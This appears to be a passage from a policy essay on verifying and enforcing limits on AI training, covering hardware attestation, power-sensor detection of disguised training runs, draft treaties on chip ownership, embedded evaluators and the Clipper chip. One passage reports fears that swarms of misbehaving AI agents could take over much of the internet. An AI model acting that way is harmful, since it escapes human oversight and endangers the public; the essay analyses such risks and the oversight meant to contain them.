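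A guarantee processor can sign statements about the work it has observed, and processors in different enclosures can combine their records. A company could use this more powerful form of attestation to prove that it had trained a model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations without revealing the exact number.

The processor can also enforce rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it could block a large computation that lacked a current licence, or halt training if a model scored too high on a capability test. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could have the power to set and change these rules. The processor might need an update every three months to keep its rules and security fixes up to date, and would block the AI chip if none arrived.

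The argument for blocking is that the threat of punishment doesn't deter everyone. A terrorist group may not care about punishment, and a powerful state may be able to resist it. Blocking can also be very private. Under Foster's proposed operating licences, for example, no official has to see the computation.

The power to restrict computing raises a larger objection than the power to observe it, partly because a mistaken refusal does more harm than a mistaken report. Whoever controls the rules in the chip can also act alone, whereas someone who only observes has to persuade a court, a regulator or another government to act, and any of them can refuse. The rules could cover anything the processor can recognise, so a government could use a system built to limit giant training runs against a company it disliked. Better encryption doesn't answer this objection, because the person abusing the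 power may not need to see any private data.

Sharing control among several states helps less than it might seem because the updates are compulsory. Suppose five states control the rules and any three can approve an update. No state can add a restriction alone, but any three can stop every chip by refusing to approve the next update. Requiring four approvals makes new restrictions harder to pass but lets any two states stop the chips.

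One remedy is to let chips keep working under the old rules when no update arrives, though this could leave security flaws unrepaired. Petrie and colleagues also list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible basic rules. If these workloads included small computations, and the chip could run them even after missing an update, most owners would have little to fear from a dispute between governments.

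### What is ready to use

Petrie and colleagues are confident that engineers can build some version of their device, but expect the early ones to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated the feasibility of 20 mechanisms for monitoring AI hardware, verifying claims about it or enforcing rules on it. The scale has four levels. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working systems or prototypes, and "near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are ideas that nobody clearly knows how to build. The five monitoring mechanisms received these ratings:

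| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Currently deployable |
| Software that sorts AI training from other work | Currently deployable with a cooperative operator, near-term with a dishonest one |
| Identity checks on customers | Near-term |
| Measuring power use | Currently deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |

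The mechanisms that are ready mostly use information that somebody already collects, and they work best when the operator is honest. Counting operations on the chip itself would give much better evidence, but Ansari cites an estimate that this would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years before enough chips had it. He found that, of all 20 mechanisms, the ones a treaty would most need, including on-chip counting and cryptographic proof of training, were the least mature. Governments that signed a strict treaty soon would therefore have to do without the methods that best protect privacy, and might give human inspectors wide access instead.

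In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from Oxford University, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful about devices placed beside the chips. Nobody can check the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so a foreign government could never be sure that a new feature inside one had no secret purpose. A separate device with a narrow task can use older, simpler components that both sides can inspect. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install such devices in as little as several months. They judged that governments could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing in 2025, but could after five years of serious effort.

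#### A data centre that neither side controls

The Oxford plan replaces Shavit's trusted cluster with a neutral data centre that the parties to an agreement build and guard together. An AI company's own computers would produce "cryptographic commitments", short strings that don't reveal the data but can later be used to check whether the data have been changed. The commitments could come from the confidential-computing features of existing chips or from new equipment on the network cables. The company would later bring the data to the neutral centre, where programs would confirm that the data matched the commitments and check the data against the rules.

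As with SecureDNA, both sides have information to protect. The company wants to keep its model secret, and the inspectors may need to keep their tests secret. A test of what a model knows about biological weapons can itself contain dangerous information, and a company that saw the questions in advance could train its model to pass. But if the company can't read the test, it can't be sure that the test does only what the inspectors say.

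Restricting the answers to yes or no prevents a test from copying the model. A thousand such answers carry at most 1,000 bits, whereas a model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each contains 1.6 trillion bits. A single answer can still do damage if it reveals whether the training data include a particular person's medical file or a rival's stolen document. Harack and colleagues suggest further programs that would examine a secret test and confirm its purpose, but accept that these may never be perfect.

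Organisations have already tried parts of this approach. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The participants could inspect one another's code and then run it on private data from several organisations. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for checking commercial models, but would not rely on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China. He also notes that programmers can write software that keeps only the result, whereas human inspectors can't choose to forget what they have seen.

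That advantage lasts only as long as software does all the checking. The Oxford report leaves negotiators to decide whether people should step in when the automated result is unclear. If people do step in, a false alarm could lead to someone reading the data that the system was built to hide.

#### Watching machines or watching people

In July 2025, the same month as the Oxford report, the research organisation RAND published a working paper with a similarly hopeful conclusion. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six approaches. Three use hardware: security features inside chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence agencies.

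Baker and colleagues consider the six approaches largely independent, so combining them could catch violations that any one would miss. If each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, all six together would have a 98% chance. False alarms would also accumulate. If each approach wrongly flagged 1% of honest operators, about 6% would be flagged at least once.

The hardware approaches still need substantial research, while the other three could start with little preparation. This should worry people who object to surveillance, because the methods available soonest are directed at employees. An engineer may be more troubled by an interview about her colleagues than by a sensor on a power cable. Baker and colleagues say better lie detection might make interviews more effective, but warn that governments could abuse it.

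They acknowledge that verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power, and they propose several safeguards. Inspectors would use confidential methods wherever possible. Both sides would vet the recording devices and sensors and limit what these could do. Several parties would have to approve any enforcement action that the hardware made possible. The system would apply only to computing on the scale of thousands of advanced chips running for months.

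The limit on scale protects individuals most, since they will not own thousands of such chips, but it may not last. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic case, that developers will learn to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that inspectors would then have to cover the small ones too. How low a worldwide limit might have to be is a separate question, but a company with a few hundred chips can't count on staying exempt.

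### Sensing from outside the chip

A sensor on the power supply lets an inspector learn something about a chip without relying on software the chip's owner controls. In April 2026, Ansari could find no published study of how often such sensors mistake other work for AI training. Two experiments later that year began to address this question.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 language models with 4 billion to 21 billion weights, performed other calculations or sat idle. The classifier they built from these recordings distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

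Training is recognisable partly because the computer pauses its main calculations to adjust the model's weights, which draws power in a distinctive pattern. Gargiulo and Kulp made 680 recordings of training that they had tried to disguise. Their classifier often missed one kind of disguised training, but after they added a rule for that kind, the detector caught at least 98% of it.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a detector that compares the current a chip draws with recordings of work the operator has declared. It raises an alarm at anything else, so it needs no examples of forbidden training. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small model of 168 million weights. The declared work was inference and idling. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, including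 training he had disguised. In a day of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden episodes that he scored, usually within about three seconds.

The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all except about 28 minutes of that time. The test therefore shows little about a data centre that is busy serving customers. There were no false alarms in those 28 minutes, but that is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as six an hour.

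Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would be far too many for a large data centre. With 100,000 chips, it would mean about 270,000 false alarms a day. To get only ten a day, each chip would have to average 27 years between false alarms. Inspectors looking for large training runs could respond only when thousands of chips raised alarms together, which should help a great deal if the errors are independent. They may not be, because many chips in a data centre often switch to the same new task at once.

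An alarm from Kimpson's detector also means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. When he ran ordinary non-AI calculations that were not on the list, the detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time. When he left idling out of the recordings, it was in alarm for nearly all of the chip's idle time. A classifier trained to recognise AI training raised no alarms during the non-AI work, but it raised three false alarms during the 28 minutes of declared inference.

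A detector that compares a chip's work with a list therefore works only if the operator declares everything the chip does, whereas a ban on certain training runs leaves all other work alone. Declaring everything is a small burden for a company running one model all day. A university whose researchers often try new programs would have to declare each kind of work in advance or explain frequent alarms. Inspectors could also learn a good deal about the research from the list, even though the sensor reads no files.

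Electrical signals can also reveal content. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that recovered model weights and users' text from physical signals of this kind. Their own classifier lost little accuracy when they cut the number of measurements 256-fold, so an inspector might be able to use a much cruder sensor that reveals less. The data centre's owner would still want independent tests of what a skilled attacker could extract from the sensor's recordings before trusting it.

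In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that power measurements alone put only a weak limit on how much hidden computing could have taken place, so inspectors would need to combine them with other checks.

#### Fingerprinting a data centre's traffic

Another proposal, from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), is a gateway device that would hash all traffic between an AI cluster and the outside world. Inspectors would receive the hashes, and the operator would keep the original data. Inspectors could later choose some hashes and require the operator to bring the matching data to a secure facility, where programs would check whether the data fits the work the operator had declared.

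The device uses glass splitters in the optical cables to send the operator a copy of everything that goes to the inspector, so the operator can confirm that only hashes are leaving. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. A secret computation could still run inside the data centre, but the operator would have trouble getting its results out without leaving a record.

The same sampling formula applies here. If an operator has misreported 0.1% of the records, checking 3,200 at random will find at least one misreported record with probability 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96%, however many records there are. Cankaya and colleagues intend the device for data centres with 100,000 or more AI chips, and expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. The device is still only a design, so its false-alarm rate has not been measured.

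### Inference and private conversations

Checks on training mainly put a company's secrets at risk. Training data can include personal information, but few organisations carry out large training runs, and each run eventually ends. Inference goes on all day, and its data are users' questions and the model's answers. Baker and colleagues include these questions and answers among the data that an agreement might cover, for instance if it required companies to filter out certain requests.

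Inspectors could check compliance with some rules on inference without reading any conversations. Shavit suggests that chips could save fingerprints of a model's weights while it answers users, which would let inspectors confirm that a company was running an approved model. To check a limit on total inference, they would need only usage data. But checking that particular answers came from the declared model is more intrusive, because a program has to give the model the original questions again and compare the replies. Checking a rule about what people may use a model for is the most intrusive, because a person or program has to judge what each conversation means.

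The traffic fingerprints can create a privacy problem even if the check itself is private. Cankaya and colleagues designed their device mainly for data centres that answer users' requests. The inspector would get only hashes, but the operator would have to store the requests and answers for as long as the agreement required. Suppose a service handles a billion messages a day and inspectors check 3,200 of them. Each message would have about one chance in 300,000 of reaching the checking program, but the company would have to keep all billion. Hackers could steal the stored messages, and police could ask a court for them.

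Such a duty would also conflict with one benefit Harack hopes for, AI services that can prove to their customers that they retain no data. A short deadline would reduce the conflict. If inspectors had to choose their samples within a day, the company could then delete everything else, but nobody could check the deleted messages if a suspicion arose later.

Judging the purpose of conversations again raises the problem of false alarms. A program that examined a billion conversations a day and wrongly flagged just 0.01% of them would pick out 100,000 innocent ones daily, and someone would probably have to read them to clear them. A rule on what AI may be used for would therefore bring inspectors much closer to the access that Plan A's critic feared than any rule on training would.

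For this kind of rule, blocking requests may protect privacy better than monitoring them. Petrie and colleagues describe a sealed device that would run a model with safeguards the user can't remove, while keeping the user's data hidden from the developer. If the device blocked a request without reporting it, a false alarm would deprive the user of an answer but would not expose the conversation. The people who wrote the safeguards would still decide what everyone else could use the model for.

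## Enforcing a worldwide limit on AI development

An export rule can work even if a few small violators escape, but a worldwide limit meant to prevent a catastrophe can't allow many exceptions. Its enforcers have to find everyone capable of breaking it, and as training methods improve, that may eventually include people with a few chips in a spare room. Within AI, the surveillance objection is therefore strongest against a worldwide limit. The fear that such a limit would lead to the monitoring of everybody has a precedent in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which considers dangerous inventions in general.

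### One person who can destroy a city

Bostrom asks what would happen if somebody discovered an easy way to destroy a city with materials that anyone can get, such as glass, metal and batteries. Governments couldn't take the materials away, or make people forget the method once it was public. Threats of punishment would stop most people but not all. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would go ahead anyway, which in a world of 8 billion means more than 8,000 people. The police would have to catch each of them during the preparations, which would require watching everyone.

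Bostrom illustrates this with a "freedom tag", a device that everyone wears around their neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, an officer looks at the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have their own sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles. Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year.

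The system blurs intimate parts of the body, and both software and people supervise the officers. But if the software wrongly flagged each wearer just once a year, officers would still watch about 22 million innocent people a day. At a minute each, about 46,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could check them all, so a shortage of staff would not prevent such a system.

Bostrom leaves open whether these powers should be developed, though he says the case for them is stronger the likelier such an invention is. He warns that they could protect despots from rebellion and make people afraid to say anything unusual. Even a system that a government kept switched off until an emergency would carry a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". A reader commenting on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom, complains that his opponents often misread him as endorsing mass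 surveillance, when he calls it necessary only if a sufficiently terrible technology exists.

Training an advanced AI model doesn't yet fit Bostrom's description, because it takes thousands of scarce and expensive chips. Bostrom calls restricting materials a great way to deal with some threats, but says it fails when the ingredients are everywhere. A limit on AI would therefore start as a restriction on chips. Whether it could remain one depends on how long training needs so many of them.

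### A limit of eight chips

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), believe that AI much more intelligent than people would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like present methods. They want a worldwide ban on developing such AI, which would include making it illegal for an individual to own more than about eight unmonitored H100 chips.

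They favour a low limit because nobody knows how large a data centre can be before it becomes dangerous. They argue that a limit that is too high could lead to everyone's death, while one that is too low would hamper a few people's interesting projects. They add that nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. This is a good argument for a low limit but not for any particular number, since by the same reasoning four chips would be safer than eight. The argument against going lower is that each reduction would subject more chip owners to the rule.

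*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turns the idea into a draft treaty. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI. Anyone with more than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in total), or other chips with the same total performance, would have to keep them in a monitored data centre. A coalition led by the United States and China would search for existing chips using supply records, electricity data, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and inspections.

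The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would require neither. People could keep using existing models.

The chip limit enforces the 10²⁴ threshold much better than the 10²² threshold. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10²³ operations a year, so their owner would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. But the same owner could pass 10²² in about 18 days without being inspected. Officials would have to either monitor small owners too or accept that some would train models without approval.

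Officials would also need some information about people below the limit, because without a record of who buys chips, they couldn't tell someone who owns seven chips from someone who owns seventy.

### How quickly the limit would erode

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI won't always require enormous computing power. Even if a ban stopped new models, researchers could study the existing ones and use what they learned to invent more efficient methods. Developers could then train increasingly capable models without exceeding a limit on chips.

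Eight H100s running at 40% of their top speed perform about 10²³ operations a year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today needs about 1,000 times as many. That gap closes in a little over six years if better methods cut the required computation threefold each year, and in three years if they cut it tenfold each year.

Researchers disagree widely about how fast the computation needed for a given level of AI performance is falling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that this requirement halved about every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. A direct comparison of models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) produced a median of about tenfold, but the researchers consider the method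 quite unreliable because they had so little data. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold.

| Yearly reduction in computation needed | Years until eight H100s are enough | Years until one H100 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 7.0 | 9.1 |
| 3-fold | 6.3 | 8.2 |
| 10-fold | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The table gives the time until an owner could start a year-long run, so the finished model would arrive a year later.

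The price of *using* a model of a given ability falls much faster, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts the drop at 9-fold to 900-fold each year. That drop also reflects better hardware, companies' pricing decisions, and the practice of spending more on training to make a model cheaper to run, none of which would help someone who had to train a model on eight H100s.

Small owners may also benefit less from new methods than large companies do. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over ten years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests, based on experiments, that the gain could have been only 20-fold for tiny runs of 10¹⁶ operations. A run of 10²³ operations is much larger, but the result is a reason to doubt that someone with eight chips benefits fully from progress at the largest companies. The same paper attributes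 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to one change in how engineers design language models. If future progress also comes in jumps, a limit might hold for years and then fail within months.

#### How many owners

The number of owners to watch depends on how ownership is distributed, and there is no good public count. A run of 10²⁶ operations in one year takes about 7,900 H100s. As a rough model, suppose that 100 owners have at least that many today and that the computation needed falls threefold a year, so that about 880 chips are enough after two years. The number of owners with enough chips might then grow to 900 if ownership is widely spread, but only to 300 if it is concentrated.

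| Years from now | H100s needed for a one-year run | Owners, if widely spread | Owners, if concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,900 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 880 | 900 | 300 |
| 4 | 98 | 8,100 | 900 |
| 6 | 11 | 72,900 | 2,700 |

The starting figure and both growth rates are assumptions, and the model leaves out new chips bought in the meantime. At a tenfold reduction each year, the same growth would take less than three years. Barnett reports that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, which supports the lower figures at first. He expects chips to spread more widely unless governments intervene.

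Even 72,900 owners would be only about one for every 110,000 people on Earth, so monitoring them would be far narrower than putting a freedom tag on everybody. But most of the owners would no longer be AI companies, and inspectors would have to examine what university departments, small firms and some individuals were computing. A few years later, a single chip might be enough. Barnett thinks that controls on computing power would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. AI would then resemble Bostrom's case, because the ingredients would be in ordinary homes.

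### Banning the research

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to ban research as well. If a ban slowed improvement to 1.5-fold a year, eight H100s would take about 17 years to catch up with today's 10²⁶ runs. Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, and enforce this partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

Barnett suggests tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. He notes that relatively few people can currently make important advances, so a government would have trouble recruiting them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. Supervision might therefore cover only a small number of people. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and restrictions on people would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

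The research ban is the part of the treaty most vulnerable to the surveillance objection. Inspectors can count chips and measure their electricity use without learning much about the owner's work, but they have to examine the content of research to tell whether it is forbidden. The privacy-preserving designs for data centres don't help here, because no program can confirm what a scientist has been thinking about while revealing nothing else.

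If supporters of the limit let research continue, they have to keep extending the monitoring to smaller owners of chips. Banning research would make the chip limit last longer, but they would then have to supervise scientists. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", although they think the present course is riskier in this respect too.

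### The exchange of 2023

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tried to answer such fears in 2023 under the heading "No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State". He cited Shavit's design for checking training runs as evidence that monitoring could protect privacy. A commenter replied by citing a post by someone working in AI policy, who thought that every plausible future after human-level AI involved global surveillance or globally centralised power. The commenter thought it was understandable for people to believe that somebody was proposing surveillance.

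The commenter pointed out that Shavit's scheme was unfinished and predicted that if developers learned to train models over ordinary internet connections, proposals to watch data centres would become more invasive. Barnett has since described what governments might do in that situation. They could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the number of chips that people may own without monitoring, ask internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, or assign intelligence agencies to find hidden training runs. The last two would involve watching networks that everyone uses. The commenter was largely right that supporters' proposals would become more invasive, although training across scattered machines remains far behind training in a data centre and has not reached a dangerous scale.

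The draft treaty also supports the commenter's doubt that governments would choose the private version of a monitoring system, at least early on. Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, because reliable checks probably require it, and develop less intrusive hardware checks over time. Barnett says that if rival states didn't trust the checks, they might demand full visibility into what every chip was doing. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm they were off.

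The commenter's final argument is that if AI systems come to do most of the thinking that matters, a government that decides which of them may exist will have enormous power, even if its monitoring is perfectly private. A fixed cap on computation limits this power because it treats all models of the same size alike. But the draft treaty also requires officials to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and officials who can refuse approval can favour some developers over others. Requiring developers only to report these runs would remove much of that discretion, but also a chance to stop a dangerous run. The commenter accepted that such powers might be needed to prevent something worse, but wanted supporters to be honest about the danger.

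### Critics who doubt that a limit can work

Some critics think a worldwide limit would fail however much monitoring governments accepted. Koonin (2026), a former science under secretary at the American energy department, argues in *Regulating AI Development* that there can be no equivalent of the IAEA for AI. He points out that nuclear weapons require large plants and rare materials that inspectors can find, whereas AI models are software that people can copy in seconds, and the methods for building them are public. In his view, "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice" to develop AI from a bedroom.

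Koonin is right about copying finished models, but he exaggerates how easily someone could train an advanced one in a bedroom. He says that training a model with 70 billion weights would look like weather forecasting from outside. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each piece of text, so a run on 15 trillion pieces would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Eight H100s would need more than 60 years. Renting enough chips to do it faster would cost nearly $9 million at $2 per chip per hour, and a cloud company would notice a customer spending that much. The experiments with power sensors also suggest that inspectors could learn to tell training from other calculations, although nobody has shown this across a whole data centre. Training in a bedroom may become possible if training needs keep falling, in which case his objection would be about how long a limit would last.

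Koonin's second argument is that governments would have strong reasons to cheat because AI brings military advantages. He expects democracies to comply openly, but not authoritarian states. He also doubts that voters would give up better medicine and faster economic growth for long. If he is right, a limit could reduce people's privacy without preventing the danger. The draft treaty tries to address cheating by letting the United States and China gather information independently, so that neither has to trust the other. That would help them detect violations, but it doesn't ensure that they would agree to the treaty or stay in it.

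In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor extended their earlier objection to licensing. They oppose nonproliferation (keeping powerful AI in few hands), partly because the necessary knowledge is already widespread. They also argue that if most products depended on a few permitted models, one flaw could affect them all. They prefer resilience, meaning defences that work no matter who has the technology. This approach doesn't require monitoring developers, but it depends on the defences being good enough, so it can't replace a worldwide limit for someone who expects a single hidden model to kill everyone.

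Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, takes the argument further in *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025). He regards AI as one use of a worldwide system of computing power, networks, data and software, and concludes that governing AI in general would require controlling the whole system. He would regulate particular uses instead. MIRI's draft treaty doesn't go that far, because it leaves most computers unrestricted. But the chip limits cover some computing power, the research ban covers some software, and Barnett's fallback measures would extend the controls to networks.

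### Whether waiting would make things worse

Supporters reply that refusing modest monitoring now may lead to much harsher monitoring later. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, bases this argument on the difference between training a model and running it. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A million chips could form at most 100 clusters of 10,000, but 125,000 clusters of eight. A government can therefore concentrate on the large clusters if it prevents a dangerous model from being trained, but has to worry about the small ones too once the model exists.

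Even if a state deleted a model, it could never prove to its rivals that it had destroyed every copy. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors would therefore have to confirm that chips were running only approved models, or look for forbidden uses, which could expose people's conversations.

Bostrom also argues that governments that build a fairly careful monitoring system in a calm period might avoid building a worse one in a panic. This is a serious answer to the assumption that rejecting a rule means avoiding surveillance, since a government that has just seen a catastrophe is unlikely to begin with the most private design.

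But the argument persuades only people who expect governments to restrict AI eventually, or who think they should have the option. Someone who thinks governments should never have that power may be glad to see the opportunity pass. Barnett also says it may be impossible to know when the opportunity has passed, and so recommends acting early. That advice would apply in almost any year, so it doesn't show that now is the time to act.

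The limit would erode even if governments acted early. If research continues, a limit of eight chips covers today's largest runs for only about three to six years at the middle estimates. An early start would give governments more years of relatively light monitoring before they had to extend it or give up, but those years would be valuable mainly if researchers used them to make AI safer.

### Watching a few laboratories instead

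Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants to slow development without a worldwide limit. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in September that independent evaluators work inside each leading AI company with access like an employee's. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in some banks, and Koonin also sees merit in the idea. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation on November 30. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely.

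*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes a plan by Dario Amodei that would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a leading model or using it internally. Companies would also have to accept outside testing and give evaluators "roughly employee-like access". The government could block a release, and even internal training, through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Another rule would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry, and companies would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build its successors. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the plan, says that the rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier and that Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself.

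#### Who would be watched

The plan would affect far fewer people than a limit on private chips would. They are mainly the companies' staff, who could avoid the evaluators by changing jobs, whereas everyone would have to wear Bostrom's freedom tag regardless of their job.

The evaluators would still see a great deal inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes access to internal systems, staff and documents. It recommends first assessing how companies monitor and restrict the AI agents they use internally, and whether their models behave as intended. Enforcing a waiting period before a new model can be used for AI research would probably also require checking what employees ask it to do. Evaluators should not automatically get whatever access employees have to customers' conversations, because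 they don't need it for most of this work.

A company's trade secrets would be at greater risk than under Shavit's design, but evaluators can notice problems that nobody wrote a test for. GovAI recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear procedures for raising serious concerns. The reports would also let outsiders judge whether the evaluators were doing their job.

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. As long as access is voluntary, the company can decide how much evaluators see, which protects its secrets better than it protects the public. Amodei accepts that voluntary measures are not enough, and Stanton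 reports him saying that one company's defection could put the public at risk.

#### How long that would be enough

The plan's small reach may not last, because other developers will catch up. If the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls 2.7-fold a year, a company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could match their present models in about 2.3 years, or in one year if it falls tenfold. A company with a hundredth of their computing power would need about 4.6 years or two years. The leaders would have more capable models by then, so a law that covered only companies near the frontier might no longer apply to anyone training models as capable as today's.

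This matters because some of the dangers that worry Amodei begin at a fixed level of ability and aren't limited to the most advanced models of the day. He fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could be capable of taking over much of the internet. Agents with that ability would still be dangerous if a smaller company developed them two years later, unless defences had improved. Amodei expects AI to provide some of the best defences, and thinks that even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. The plan could plausibly gain that much time before many more developers catch up, especially if efficiency improves at the slower rates, but it would offer less protection against a developer who ignored the research.

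Foreign companies are a more immediate gap, because evaluators inside American companies can't see what Chinese ones are doing. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Amodei therefore relies on export controls to preserve the lead and hopes for some international coordination. This means his plan needs some of the monitoring of chips and cloud customers already described, even though it doesn't limit private ownership.

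Amodei accepts that light rules may not always be enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote in June 2026 that the most powerful systems might come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", and that governments might then need more aggressive measures. He would design today's rules for the dangers now emerging, while laying the foundations for a faster response. He also warns that AI could help governments spy on their citizens and seize power, which gives him reason to avoid giving them more control than necessary. Barnett would reply that by the time the danger is obvious, a limit may require far more intrusive enforcement or may no longer be possible.

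The two sides agree on keeping track of chips. Mowshowitz (2026), who considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he and Amodei both support the Chip Security Act. MIRI's treaty would also depend on knowing where the chips are. A record of large shipments would reveal little about individuals today, but it would make a limit on private owners easier to impose later.

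## Encryption: the Clipper chip and Apple's photo scanning

Much of the argument over AI limits is about what governments would do later, so both sides look to older cases for evidence. Opponents of chip tracking cite the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls that the American government introduced in 1993 and that had failed by 1996. In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to check its customers' photos for child abuse images, which it abandoned in December 2022. This case is harder for supporters of privacy-preserving designs, because the surveillance objection won even though Apple would have seen almost nothing.

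### A telephone with a spare key

By the early 1990s anyone could get encryption that the police couldn't break, and officials feared wiretaps would stop working. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American government's codebreaking agency, designed a chip that would encrypt calls strongly but let the police decrypt them. Manufacturers didn't have to use the chip, but the government hoped its own purchases would make it a standard.

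When two people with Clipper phones spoke, the phones agreed on a new 80-bit "session key" and encrypted the call with it. There are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible session keys, so a machine testing a trillion a second would need some 38,000 years to try them all. Each chip also had a permanent "unit key", which it used to encrypt the session key. The chip combined the encrypted session key with its serial number, encrypted this packet with another key common to all Clipper chips, and sent it along with the call.

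The government split every unit key between two holders. Suppose the key is 1011 and the first holder gets four random digits, 0110. The second holder gets a 1 wherever those digits differ from the key and a 0 wherever they agree, which gives 1101. Anyone with both parts can work out the key, but either part alone reveals nothing about it. NIST, the American standards agency, was to keep one part and a division of the Treasury the other.

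Police with legal authority for a wiretap would record the call and use the common key to read the chip's serial number. They would send that number and proof of their authority to both holders, and each would return its part of the unit key. Police would then combine the parts and use the unit key to decrypt the session key, which would decrypt the conversation.

Splitting each key between two holders meant that no single corrupt official could open a call. But both holders belonged to the executive branch, which also ran the FBI and the NSA, so the arrangement protected callers better against a thief than against the government. SecureDNA's keyservers would have the same weakness if one government had power over enough of them. The unit key also never changed, so once the police had it, only their promise to delete it would stop them from decrypting any other call on that phone that they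 had recorded.

### Why Clipper failed

Clipper's design gave officials access to the content of calls. Once the police had decrypted a call, they could hear all of it, not only the relevant minutes.

It also covered every owner of a Clipper phone, suspect or not. Suppose 10 million people had bought one and the police had tapped 1,000 phones a year. The government would have held the keys to 10,000 phones for each one tapped that year, and a spy who broke into both stores could have stolen every key.

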